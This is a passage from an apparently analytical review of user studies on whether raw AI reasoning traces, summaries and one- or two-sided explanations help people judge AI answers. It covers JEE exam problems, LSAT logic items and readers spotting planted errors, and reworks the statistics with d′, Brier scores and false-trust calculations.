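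That participant was wrong, because the AI's recommendation matched the real project's decision in every case. For the same reason, the study can't show whether detail helps people catch bad advice. Chance could also explain the differences between the two versions with explanations, and a programming error made some code changes appear more often with one version than another.

None of these experiments used texts as long as a typical raw trace. Two other studies showed full traces, but neither isolated the effect of length. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) took its full traces from gpt-oss-20b and its summaries from GPT-5, so a difference between the two displays could come from the models. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by summarizing the traces of a single model. Their participants judged 57.3% of answers to be right when they saw only the answer,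 58.5% with a summary and 64.5% with the raw trace. These results are consistent with longer traces raising reliance, but with 25 people in each group, the six-point gap between summary and raw trace could easily be chance. A raw trace also differs from its summary in much more than length.

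## Judging answers to hard exam questions

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged more answers to be right when they saw a raw trace than when they saw the answer alone. This is harmful only if the extra answers they accepted included wrong ones. The abstract suggests that they did, since it describes traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative". But in the detailed results, people who read raw traces accepted a larger share of the right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of the wrong ones. With only 25 people per display, chance could explain much of this.

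### Problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people can't check an AI's answer themselves. Someone who can solve a problem compares the AI's answer with their own, and the text beside it hardly matters. So the researchers recruited high-school graduates online and gave them physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The problems came from JEEBench, a set of 515 that *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) introduced to test language models.

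The exam is hard even for people who have prepared for it. JEE (Advanced) (2026), the exam's organizing body, reported that 179,694 candidates sat both papers in May 2026 and that 92 of 360 marks were enough for a place on the main rank list.

One problem in the experiment gives four possible answers for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The key step is to add the values of this expression at x and −x, which gives x² cos x and eliminates eˣ. Integrating by parts twice then gives π²/4 − 2. A reader who has never learned these methods can't tell whether someone else has applied them correctly.

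Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. For each problem, they first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. If they said they knew the answer, they gave it. They then saw the model's answer in one of five displays and said whether they thought it was correct. They also rated their confidence and trust, and said whether the model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer.

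Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, so accepting a wrong answer cost them as much as rejecting a right one. The researchers expected the study to take about 20 minutes, or roughly two and a half per problem, which is little time to work through a raw trace full of unfamiliar algebra.

The displays differed in content as well as length. The raw trace for the integral contains a derivation of the trick, a question about whether it is always valid, a second derivation and a final check of how to format the answer. The summary gives the method and the result without the second derivation. The summary and the one-sided explanation were each limited to 250 words, and the two-sided explanation was limited to 250 words per side.

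### Which answers people accepted

The first two columns of numbers come from the paper. The d′ values and their approximate 95% intervals are calculated from those columns, assuming for simplicity that every judgment was independent.

| Display | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | d′ | 95% interval for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
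| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Seeing a raw trace made them almost 15 points more likely to accept correct answers and didn't change how often they accepted incorrect ones. These data don't support the paper's conclusion that traces can hinder the detection of incorrect answers. That conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better, since people who saw them accepted incorrect answers about 4 points more often than people who saw only the answer. However, their acceptance of correct answers rose much more.

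Two other statements in the paper conflict with its own tables. All four displays brought false trust below the answer-only level of 47.3%. It was 43.9% with a one-sided explanation, 43.6% with a summary, 41.9% with a raw trace and 40.9% with a two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues say only the two-sided explanation brought it below that level. People also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with both the two-sided explanation and, by smaller margins, the summary, but the paper says this happened only with the two-sided explanation.

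A footnote in the paper attributes the high false trust in the answer-only group to people's limited knowledge of the subjects. That is probably correct, but the other groups also had limited knowledge and did somewhat better with something to read, which is an argument for the displays.

### How a trace can persuade and inform at once

The researchers' concern about persuasion is still reasonable. A raw trace could help users tell right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′), which would reduce false acceptance, but it could also make them more willing to say "right", which would increase false acceptance. If the two effects are about equal, false acceptance stays about the same.

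The threshold *c* separates the two effects. It is half the sum of the two z values with the sign reversed:

c = −½ [z(correct acceptance) + z(false acceptance)]

This gives a threshold of about −0.18 for the answer alone and −0.39 for the raw trace, so people who read traces were more inclined to say "right". If the trace had raised d′ to 0.57 but left the threshold at −0.18, people would have accepted about 68% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. They actually accepted 75% and 54%. On this reading, persuasion raised false acceptance by about 8 points, which canceled out the gain from the information in the trace.

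With the two-sided explanation, people accepted 67.7% of correct answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, almost exactly the hypothetical result. Their threshold was −0.19, nearly the same as when they saw only the answer. If the estimates are accurate, the two-sided explanation and the raw trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones by about the same amount, but only the raw trace also made them more willing to accept answers overall.

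None of the displays helped much in absolute terms. People accepted more than half of the wrong answers when shown a raw trace, and almost half when shown a two-sided explanation. A d′ of 0.57 means that a random right answer would seem sounder than a random wrong one about 66% of the time. A company that offered raw traces as a way for ordinary users to check difficult answers would be greatly overstating how much they help.

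### What 25 people per display can show

The d′ intervals in the table overlap heavily. The difference between the raw trace and the answer alone is about 0.41, with an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the trace may have helped a great deal or not at all. The evidence that it made people more likely to accept answers overall is about as weak.

The result is somewhat clearer for correct acceptance, where the simple interval for the increase with raw traces runs from about 2 to 28 points. For false acceptance, the interval runs from a decrease of about 14 points to an increase of about 14, so the study can't rule out a substantial harmful effect either.

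Even these intervals are probably too narrow. Each person made eight judgments, and someone inclined to accept everything would do so in all eight. Four of the eight problems were also the same for every participant, and the AI had answered two of those four wrongly, so half of the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two mistakes. If one of those mistakes looked especially convincing or suspicious in a raw trace, it could have shifted the result for that display.

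Palod and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for differences among people and problems. It compared each display with the two-sided explanation, so it didn't directly test whether people do worse with a raw trace than with the answer alone. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with a raw trace as with a two-sided explanation, and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.01, which is practically no difference between the raw trace and the answer alone.

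It is also uncertain whether two-sided explanations make people more accurate than seeing the answer alone. The improvement was significant in the regression (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison in the same appendix puts it at 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. Accuracy was practically identical with the two-sided explanation and the raw trace. There is stronger evidence that people accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017).

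Other experiments don't settle the question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, which supports Palod and colleagues' view of explanations. It also suggests why people resist unexplained answers. In the closing questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had submitted a different answer from the model's when it gave no explanation, and one complained that single-sentence answers felt incomplete.

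*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found much better results with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. When the AI was right, people agreed with it 89.2% of the time if they saw an explanation written by a language model and 62.5% of the time if they saw only its prediction. When the AI was wrong, they still reached the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. Explanations may have helped more here than with the integral because an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the question.

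### Results by familiarity

The paper also breaks down accuracy by what people said about each problem before seeing the AI's answer. Readers can reconstruct the number of judgments behind each figure, shown in brackets, from the paper's percentages.

| Display | Claimed to know the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
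| Raw trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
| Summary | 79.2% (24) | 51.8% (83) | 57.0% (93) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (13) | 61.0% (105) | 51.2% (82) |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% (13) | 64.0% (89) | 56.7% (90) |

The totals for the answer-only and two-sided groups come to 192 judgments each, which suggests 24 people in those groups instead of 25.

People who said they knew the answer did best with no text, as the researchers expected. The figures in this column that make the raw trace and the two-sided explanation look harmful come from only 11 and 13 judgments, so one or two different verdicts would change the ranking.

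Summaries had their worst result in the middle column, among people who thought they might solve the problem. With a summary, these people were right 51.8% of the time, the lowest figure for any display with text, though no worse than for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues suggest that such readers are the most easily misled by a short account of how the model got its answer. A person with partial knowledge might recognize the method in a summary and assume that the details were right.

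The experiment was designed to study people who couldn't solve the problem. With a raw trace, they had the highest accuracy of any group, 58.9%, and the lowest false trust, 43.9%. With the answer alone, their accuracy was 46.7% and their false trust was 54.3%. One-sided explanations helped them little, with false trust still at 53.6%. According to the paper, they did much better with traces, summaries or two-sided explanations than with no text.

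People in the answer-only group said they knew the answer immediately more often (35 of 192 cases) than people in the raw-trace group (11 of 200). Participants gave this rating before seeing the AI's answer to that problem, so much of the difference probably comes from which people happened to be in each group. Reading long traces on earlier problems may also have made people more modest about later ones.

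If the first explanation is correct, the overall figures understate how much raw traces helped, because more people in the answer-only group could draw on their own knowledge. When cases in which people claimed to know the answer are excluded, the raw-trace group accepted 69 of 93 right answers and 51 of 96 wrong ones. The answer-only group accepted 41 of 79 right answers and 45 of 78 wrong ones. The raw-trace group therefore accepted right answers 22 percentage points more often and wrong answers about 5 points less often. This comparison was made after the fact and relies on a self-rating that the display might have influenced, so it is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a finding.

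### When people found a trace helpful

The strongest evidence for the researchers' worry comes from asking people whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes in 56.5% of cases with a raw trace, 64.0% with a summary, 72.4% with a two-sided explanation and 83.0% with a one-sided explanation. Yet a different model had written the one-sided explanations without seeing the original reasoning. People were judging how clear the text was, and could not tell whether it described what the model had done.

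When people found a raw trace helpful, they accepted most answers, right or wrong. The percentages in the paper correspond to 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones, a d′ of only about 0.2. When they did not find the trace helpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.8. So people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace helpful, and they rejected most wrong answers only when they did not.

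Palod and colleagues argue that the higher accuracy with unhelpful traces doesn't mean those traces were better explanations. Distrust happened to help because most of the answers that came with them were wrong. The majority was small, though, at 49 of 87. If the AI had been equally likely to be right or wrong, people who merely rejected more answers would have done no better than chance. These readers also seem to have been selective, since they accepted right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones.

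The results for summaries weakly support the idea that tidying up a trace removes useful reasons for doubt. When people found a summary unhelpful, they rejected 75% of answers, but their accuracy was only 58.3%, compared with 66.7% when they found a raw trace unhelpful.

Another possible explanation is the order of the questions. Participants decided whether the answer was right before they said whether the reasoning had helped, so they may have been more inclined to call the reasoning helpful if they had just accepted the answer. The study therefore can't show that a clear trace caused people to accept an answer.

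### What two-sided explanations add

Palod and colleagues based the two-sided explanation on peer review, in which reviewers describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. The model that writes the two sides isn't told whether the answer is right, and it has to find something to say against a correct answer and for an incorrect one.

On the integral, which the AI got right, the case for the answer is an ordinary derivation, and the case against is a list of mistakes someone could make. For example, getting −1 instead of 1 for one of the smaller integrals would lead to π²/4 + 2, another of the four options, but the case against includes no argument that the AI made this mistake. A reader who can do the calculation will see that the objection fails. One who can't may notice only that every objection begins with "if".

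That difference might explain how two-sided explanations help people who can't check the mathematics. When an answer is wrong, the model may find an actual error, and its objection may sound more definite, though the experiment didn't test this. The simpler explanation, that any objection makes people more cautious, doesn't fit the results, because caution alone would have lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers, which was 7 points higher than with the answer alone.

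Raw traces did worst when people found them helpful, with people right in 55.8% of cases and false trust at 43.9%. Two-sided explanations did better here too. When people found them helpful, they were right in 64.0% of cases and their false trust was 36.1%. A reader who finds a two-sided explanation clear has understood an objection to the answer as well as a defense of it, and so is less likely to accept the answer just because the explanation is clear.

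The two-sided explanations could be twice as long as the one-sided ones, so comparing them doesn't fully separate the effect of the objections from the effect of length. A 500-word defense of the answer would have done so, but the researchers didn't include one. They also didn't show anyone a raw trace together with objections to it, although a product could easily offer both.

### When fewer answers are wrong

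The researchers chose the problems so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. This makes the experiment efficient, since it collects as many judgments of wrong answers as of right ones, but it also makes false trust look high. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong,

false trust = *w* × false acceptance / [*w* × false acceptance + (1 − *w*) × correct acceptance]

For raw traces, when *w* is one half, this is 0.5 × 54 / (0.5 × 54 + 0.5 × 75), or about 42%. When *w* is one tenth, it is 0.1 × 54 / (0.1 × 54 + 0.9 × 75), or about 7%.

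An error rate of one tenth is closer to what people would encounter with a strong current model on this exam. The best model in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* scored below 40% on the original problems in 2023. In *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models answered 77% to 84% of the 2025 exam's questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the other leading models and the human candidates in a ByteDance test (Outlook Business, *Google's Gemini is IIT JEE Topper, Chinese AI Model Gets 4th Rank*), and models have improved since then.

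If one answer in ten were wrong, false trust would differ little between the displays: about 9% with the answer alone, 8% with a summary or a one-sided explanation, and 7% with a raw trace or a two-sided explanation. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have a false trust of 10% and would judge about 90 answers in 100 correctly. Someone who judged as people did with raw traces would judge about 72 correctly, because they would reject a quarter of the correct answers.

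The choice between raw traces and two-sided explanations also depends on how many answers are wrong. When half were wrong, people were equally accurate with both. If only 10 out of 100 were wrong, people with raw traces would accept between six and seven more right answers than people with two-sided explanations, and less than one more wrong answer. Two-sided explanations would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a practice problem whose answer a student can look up afterwards.

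These calculations assume that an AI's error rate doesn't affect how often people accept its right answers or its wrong ones. In practice, people who found that an AI was nearly always right would probably accept a larger share of both.

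## Solving law-school logic problems with raw or summarized traces

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people solve logic problems themselves, rather than only judge an AI's answers as in the exam experiment. A chatbot showed them its answer alone, a raw trace or a trace summary. People solved the fewest problems with the raw trace but thought they had done as well as everyone else. Both kinds of text increased trust in the AI, and neither improved scores. However, the raw traces came from a different model than the summaries, so the text may not have caused the lower scores.

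### The problems and the three displays

The ten problems were LSAT-style. One was to choose which of five statements is most like Voltaire's remark that "common sense is not so common." The best choice is probably the statement that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, since it also denies that the adjective in a stock phrase is literally true.

Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, performed equally well. They deliberately kept some that both models got wrong, and each model scored 5 out of 10 on the final set. A participant who always copied the AI could therefore expect to get about half the problems right.

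Each problem appeared next to a chat window. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem and could send as many more as they liked. In the answer-only group (187 people), GPT-5 replied with only its answer. In the summary group (189 people), GPT-5 replied with its answer and a summary of its reasoning. In the raw-trace group (183 people), the chatbot was gpt-oss-20b, and its trace appeared first. Participants in this group could then click a "Final Answer" button to see the model's answer, or they could solve the problem without it.

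Participants rated their confidence in each of their answers from 0 to 100. After the last problem, they estimated how many of the ten they had solved. The researchers promised 40 pence for an estimate that matched the actual score, though they eventually paid it to everyone. The promise gave people a reason to estimate honestly but did not reward them for solving more problems.

### Lower scores, unchanged self-estimates

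| | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Average confidence in single answers | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Share of answers that were right | 61.8% | 54.6% | 61.1% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that both raw and summarized traces would raise scores. Summaries made no detectable difference, and people who saw raw traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Every participant used the chatbot, so the study didn't test whether AI help was better than none.

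Overestimation is a person's estimate of their score minus their actual score. The raw-trace group scored 0.72 lower on average than the answer-only group, but their average estimates differed by only 0.01. Almost all the extra overestimation therefore came from solving fewer problems rather than from higher estimates.

Within each group, people's estimates of their scores also had little correlation with their actual scores (about 0.1 or less, not distinguishable from zero). If people tend to guess about 8 regardless of how they did, anything that lowers their scores will increase overestimation by nearly the same amount, even if it has nothing to do with the trace.

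An earlier workshop paper by Fernandes and colleagues gives a larger overestimation for raw traces, 3.16 problems. That analysis covered 569 people, and the individual figures varied so widely that a few impossible estimates probably raised the average. The final analysis excluded ten of these people, some for errors such as claiming to have solved more problems than there were. The scores barely changed between the two analyses, so 2.44 is the better figure.

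### Confidence in single answers

Average confidence, rated after each problem, was similar in all three groups, but people who saw raw traces were right less often. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 26.5 points, compared with 18.9 points for people who saw only the answer and 22.2 for those who saw summaries.

Fernandes and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It treats each confidence rating as a probability and compares it with the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

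Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and lower is better. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of ten answers. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The score is the total divided by the number of answers, so with six right answers it is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, and with five it is 0.34. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, however many answers are right.

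The average Brier score was 0.289 with the answer alone, 0.296 with a summary and 0.342 with a raw trace. All three are worse than the 0.25 a participant would get by leaving the confidence slider in the middle for every problem. The raw-trace group did worst mainly because it got more problems wrong. If everyone had given their group's average confidence for every problem, the scores would have been about 0.27 with the answer alone and 0.32 with a raw trace, a gap almost as large as the actual one.

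People in every group were poor at judging whether their own answers were right, with an AUC of 0.59 for the answer alone, 0.56 for raw traces and 0.59 for summaries. None of the study's measures shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers or how often they accepted its wrong ones, so people with raw traces may have copied more mistakes or rejected more good advice.

Participants' written comments weakly suggest that those who saw raw traces copied the AI more. About 35% of the raw-trace group described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group, though this difference could be due to chance. One person in the raw-trace group "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 10% of that group found the traces burdensome, including one person who asked the chatbot to shorten them.

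### Trust, enjoyment and overestimation

Seeing either raw or summarized traces raised people's trust by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Their scores on the problems did not justify this increase, which was small but statistically significant.

Enjoyment rose more, from an average of 0.73 with the answer alone to about 1.3 with either a raw trace or a summary, on a scale from −3 to +3. Participants rated how exciting, interesting, inventive and "leading edge" the product seemed, using four items from the short version of the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ). "Enjoyment" is a loose name for this, since two of the items are about novelty.

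Fernandes and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each display's effect on overestimation came through enjoyment and how much came through trust. They first estimated how much each display raised enjoyment and trust. Next, they estimated how strongly enjoyment was linked to overestimation among people with the same display and equal trust, and how strongly trust was linked to it among people with the same display and equal enjoyment. They multiplied the two estimates for enjoyment to get the size of the effect through enjoyment, and did the same for trust.

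Raw traces raised enjoyment by 0.45 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of enjoyment was associated with 0.15 standard deviations more overestimation. This gives an indirect effect through enjoyment of about 0.067 standard deviations (95% interval 0.018 to 0.129). The indirect effect through trust was about 0.02 (0.26 × 0.09), too small to distinguish from zero. Summaries gave nearly the same results. The researchers think people take a smooth, engaging exchange as a sign that they are doing well.

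The indirect effect through enjoyment is statistically significant but small. One standard deviation of overestimation was about two problems, so an effect of 0.067 standard deviations is roughly 0.14 of a problem, or a fifth of the extra overestimation with raw traces.

The analysis also can't establish that enjoyment caused any overestimation. Because the study randomized only which display each person saw, it can show that a display raised enjoyment, but the link between enjoyment and overestimation is only a correlation. A cheerful person might rate both the chatbot and their own performance highly, and someone who thinks they did well might look back on the chat more fondly. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to vary how enjoyable the text is while keeping its length and content the same.

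The contrast between enjoyment and trust is weaker still. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.65, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the coefficients of 0.15 and 0.09 are close. When the researchers analyzed trust without enjoyment, it had a significant path to overestimation. People who saw raw traces gave no higher estimates than people who saw only the answer, so any boost from enjoyment must have been too small to detect or canceled out by something else.

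The more participants said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI, the more they overestimated their scores, though the correlation was weak (0.18). A company therefore can't rely on users' own reports to identify the careful ones.

### Two models and a button

The raw-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5, a stronger model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes gpt-oss-20b as a small model that can run in 16 gigabytes of memory and performs about as well as o3-mini on common tests. Fernandes and colleagues matched the two models on the ten problems in advance, but the chatbot wrote new responses during the experiment, and these may have differed from the ones in the earlier test.

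The researchers kept some problems that GPT-5 had failed. A strong model may fail a problem once by bad luck and solve it on another attempt, while a weaker model is more likely to fail again. If GPT-5 got one more problem right than gpt-oss-20b during the sessions, that alone could explain most or all of the 0.7-problem gap. The paper doesn't report how accurate either model was during the sessions. GPT-5 may also have given better replies to participants' follow-up questions.

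The raw traces came from gpt-oss. OpenAI did not directly train these traces to be accurate or polite, and it tells developers not to show them directly to users because they may contain invented or harmful content. Another model's raw traces might be easier to use.

Fernandes and colleagues added the button so that people would form their own answer before seeing the AI's. They argue that this should have helped the raw-trace group, so the true harm from raw traces would be larger than the measured harm. But the button also let people skip the AI's answer, so someone who misread a long trace could choose wrongly when the answer would have corrected them. The button could therefore have helped or hurt the group, and the paper doesn't report how many people pressed it.

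Session times suggest that many people skimmed the raw traces. Sessions averaged 43 minutes with the answer alone, 51 with a raw trace and 59 with a summary. People with raw traces had more text to read than people with summaries but finished eight minutes sooner on average. GPT-5's response time may account for part of the difference.

People did worse with this combination of model, raw trace and button, but the study doesn't show that the raw trace was the cause. Fernandes and colleagues partly accept this, saying the result applies to an open-weight model with verbose traces. Palod and colleagues used one model's traces for both displays in the small exam experiment, and found slightly higher accuracy with raw traces than with summaries.

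The comparison between summaries and the answer alone is much sounder, since both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. Their scores differed by 0.07 problems, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 lower with summaries to 0.2 higher, so any benefit from these summaries was probably very small. The evidence that trust increased is also fairly strong, but repeated rating questions might have affected trust by themselves. After each of the ten problems, people who saw a trace or summary rated how useful the reasoning was and how confident they were in the model's answer, while the answer-only group did not.

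The lack of benefit contrasts with *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where explanations helped people considerably with LSAT questions. One possible reason is that those explanations gave arguments for an answer, whereas a trace summary describes what the model did. Another is that people in the answer-only group could keep chatting with GPT-5, so some may have asked for its reasons.

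### How readable people find raw traces

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) is an earlier test of how readable raw traces are, by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, two of whom also worked on the exam experiment. The three researchers showed 100 people short lists of facts about a person, with a question about which events happened at the same time. Each participant saw five questions with the model's answers and one of four kinds of reasoning text, so 25 people rated each kind.

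The raw traces came from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o-mini condensed them into summaries of under 100 words and wrote post hoc explanations. A simple algorithm produced the fourth kind of text, which this report calls verified traces, by picking out the facts that determine the answer. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about the text and, after the last question, how much effort the task took.

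| | Raw trace | Summary | Post hoc explanation | Verified trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Saw no major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found the task mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but a value such as 3.46 must be an average. The mental demand ratings also fit poorly with the reported p-value of 0.055, which just missed significance, because the difference between 4.65 and 2.87 is very large for a five-point scale. The difference in understanding between raw traces and summaries is better supported (p < 0.00001).

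People rated the summaries as having fewer gaps than the raw traces, even though each summary was under 100 words and left out most of its trace. They were probably responding to how smoothly the text read.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. Three of the four answered most accurately after training on R1's raw traces, the text that people found hardest to follow. Training on the verified traces, which people generally rated highest, gave some of the worst results. So a developer who trains a model to answer correctly has little reason to expect its traces to become easier to read. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use raw traces to improve the model's performance and write separate explanations for users.

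### Raw traces or summaries for users

The LSAT participants did not share this strong preference for summaries. They rated the usefulness of the reasoning at 78.6 out of 100 with raw traces and 75.1 with summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. They also thought raw traces matched the model's answers slightly better (80.6 against 76.9). Their ratings of overall workload did not differ detectably between the two formats.

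The tasks may explain the disagreement. Participants who rated R1's traces had to read them closely, whereas those solving LSAT problems could skim the text and press the button. A long trace may also seem excessive for a question that can be answered with one look at a list of dates, but reasonable for a difficult logic problem. The traces also came from different models, so R1's may have been harder to read.

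Summaries are therefore better for people who want to follow the reasoning with little effort, but neither study shows that they help people catch more errors than raw traces do. Bhambri and colleagues didn't ask anyone to find a mistake, and their prompt for the post hoc explanations told the model that its answer was correct. A clear summary of a wrong answer might have been rated just as highly.

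## Can readers find errors planted in a trace?

Two experiments have directly tested whether readers can find a mistake in an AI's reasoning. In both, the researchers planted an error in some pieces of step-by-step reasoning, left others intact, and counted how often readers reported a problem. Readers caught most contradictions, invented details and wrong calculations, but fewer than half reported an error when a necessary step was missing. These texts were only a few steps long. Experts who label errors in long traces need much more time and often disagree about where the error is.

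### A flaw in an argument about a moral scene

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

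GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers checked it for flaws, then introduced one of three kinds of error into some of it: an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. In a hypothetical example, the image shows a man taking an umbrella from a stand outside a café. Sound reasoning might be that he takes an umbrella, it belongs to another customer and he didn't ask, so this is wrong. An omission would remove the sentence about whose umbrella it is. A contradiction would be a later sentence saying the umbrella is his. An invented detail might be the owner shouting at him, which appears in neither the image nor the description.

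The d′ values below, calculated from the shares in the first column, compare each kind of damaged reasoning with intact reasoning.

| | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% false-alarm rate on intact reasoning means that the other three figures overstate how many readers noticed the damage, because some will say "yes" without having noticed it. If 15.5% of the readers who missed an omission said "yes" anyway, then only about 28% of readers noticed the omission, because 28% plus 15.5% of the other 72% is about 39%. The same correction gives about 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

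Even these figures may overstate how often readers catch errors. Readers didn't have to point to the error, so someone who objected to a correct sentence counted as having caught the planted flaw. Park and colleagues describe their question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny, but readers were told in the instructions that they would be asked about errors. That probably made them more alert than someone reading a chatbot's answer at home.

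### Why people miss omissions

An omission may be harder to spot than a contradiction or an invented detail because it leaves no wrong text to notice. It may also be only a minor error. Most readers of the umbrella example would assume that an umbrella in a public stand belongs to somebody else, so they would follow the argument without the missing sentence. Park and colleagues accept that some participants may have found the missing step too obvious to mention.

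The wording of the question could also affect how many omissions readers report. A reader who notices a gap might still say no when asked whether the reasoning contains a "factual or logical error". An AI model caught 31% of the omissions when the researchers asked it this question, and 79% when the prompt explained that an omission counts as an error. Its false alarm rate was 20% with both prompts. Nobody seems to have tested the more specific wording on people.

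Whether or not omissions matter, readers are likely to encounter many of them. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common flaw. Their figures are hard to reconcile, however. They report omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts, but in a later check with the same prompt they found an error of any kind in only 23% of the texts by GPT-5.2, one of the six.

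### Agreement with the verdict

The experiment used moral scenes from MORALISE, a collection whose labels reflect what most human annotators thought. A participant would therefore usually agree with a verdict that matched the label. Half of the verdicts in the experiment matched the labels, and half contradicted them.

| Reported an error | Verdict matched the label | Verdict went against the label |
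|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Disagreement with the verdict seems to have made people readier to report an error without making them much better at recognizing one. When the verdict went against the label, people caught contradictions 27 percentage points more often, but they also reported errors in intact reasoning 23 points more often. The gap between the two rates therefore hardly changed (51 points when the verdict matched the label, 55 when it didn't). For omissions, the gap was slightly smaller when the verdict went against the label. The figures therefore give less support than they first seem to for one of the paper's main conclusions, that people often overlook flaws in reasoning when they agree with the outcome.

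Some of these false alarms may have been fair objections. An argument for a verdict that most people reject could well contain a step they would reasonably call a mistake, even if the researchers' annotators had accepted it.

AI models that check reasoning can be swayed by the answer even more strongly. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave seven models flawed physics solutions and told them that each solution's wrong answer was known to be correct. The models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer for the same solutions, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. People who already believe an answer may read its justification in a similar way, although the experiment on moral scenes can't establish how strong that effect is.

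Park and colleagues also measured how the three responses correlated. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.82, while reporting an error had a correlation of −0.29 with agreement and −0.45 with trust. Much of the first correlation probably comes from the verdicts, since with intact reasoning a verdict that contradicted the label lowered average agreement from 5.86 to 2.54 and average trust from 4.45 to 1.97. The order of the questions may have contributed to the two negative correlations, because someone who had just reported an error would look inconsistent if they then rated the system highly. The researchers caution that their findings don't show that agreement makes people less attentive.

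Among people who read damaged reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who reported none gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for intact reasoning. People who miss an error have no reason to trust the system less, so a high trust rating doesn't show that they checked the reasoning.

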